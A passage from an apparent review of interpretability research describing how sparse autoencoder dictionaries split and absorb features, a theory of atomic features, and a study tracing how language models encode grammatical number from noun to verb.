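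Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it broke the entry for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means they captured something the smaller dictionary had missed, while others repeated what it already contained. The researchers conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

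*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting features that form a hierarchy. If so, splitting is not evidence that the model lacks the general feature. For example, suppose a model has one direction for the word "bank" and adds a second when the context is financial. A dictionary can store the sum of the two directions as a single entry, so that it needs one active entry instead of two. The general entry for "bank" then stays inactive in financial texts and looks like a detector for river banks. Shi and colleagues distinguish this effect, called *absorption*, from ordinary splitting. A researcher would count two sense-specific features, although the model has one feature for the word and one for finance.

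Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a finest level. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. They then prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many directions to describe a text exactly. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries add rarer features while keeping the common ones, and that a general feature lost through splitting eventually returns.

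The test used two models that turn whole texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones. For places, species and word prefixes, dictionaries recovered both general and specific features best at the two largest sizes, although some general features disappeared and came back. This is evidence against the view that features only become narrower as dictionaries grow. But the other 30% or so did not persist, the result depends on choosing a suitable number of active entries, and nobody has repeated the test on MLP neurons or attention heads. Parameter decomposition offers another way to get a stable count, because its number of active components hardly changed with the number available.

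### Grammatical number, from noun to verb

A single grammatical distinction is easier to follow through a whole model than a large set of meanings. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how a 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "the dogs that the woman sees". They trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors, on the output of every attention and MLP layer, and on the queries, keys and values of every head. To test an autoencoder entry, they took a sentence with a plural subject, gave the entry the value it has in the matching singular sentence, and measured how the model's preference between the singular and plural verb changed across 367 pairs of verb forms.

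On nouns, almost all the entries that mattered were for the plural. The model seems to treat the singular as the default and mark only the plural. Removing a plural entry changed the verb more than adding one did.

The plural has several entries, however. One responds to people ("women", "workers"), another to objects ("lamps", "trucks") and a third to art, learning and religion ("songs", "saints"). In sentences with a relative clause, eight entries in the token vectors had a substantial effect. Removing any one of them closed between 20% and 64% of the gap between plural and singular sentences. The eight figures add up to 360%, so they cannot be separate shares of the effect. Overlapping directions could explain this, because removing one entry would also remove part of the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders wrongly split some features.

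For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, the study examined only the token vectors. One plural entry dominated in each model, and at most two others mattered for any set of sentences. The study interprets this as a sign that larger models represent grammatical number more simply. The difference from Pythia may also be due to the dictionaries. Pythia's had 16 entries per dimension of the token vectors, while those for the larger models had only seven or eight, which leaves less room for the plural to split into several entries. In Llama, unlike in Pythia, adding the main plural entry usually changed the verb more than removing it did.

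Attention carries the information that a noun is plural to the verb along two routes. One goes directly from the noun to the last token before the verb. The other goes first to the token after the noun, where a plural noun turns off an entry in the third attention layer that would otherwise suppress plural verbs. An entry in the fifth attention layer then promotes the plural form. At the output, the model favors singular verbs by default, and a plural subject works mainly by reducing that preference.

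The fifth-layer entry also causes errors. The model copies it onto every token of the relative clause, including those where a different noun governs the next verb. After "The boys that the mother", the verb should be singular, but the entry from "boys" pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing the entry strengthened the preference for a singular verb. The entry has one clear meaning, so a test for polysemanticity would not flag it, yet it interferes with the other noun's verb agreement because it does not indicate which noun is plural.

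Solinsky and Pakhomov had more success explaining what attention heads move than where they attend. In the sentences with relative clauses, a single value entry accounted for more than half of the effect in about 54% of the connections that attention made between entries. For queries, they examined the head that contributes most to carrying the plural from the subject to the end of the phrase. Removing a single query entry weakened that connection by more than half for 11.0% of the entries, compared with 11.6% for random directions. The autoencoders reconstructed queries and keys unusually accurately, but their entries were no more informative than random directions about how the head finds the subject.
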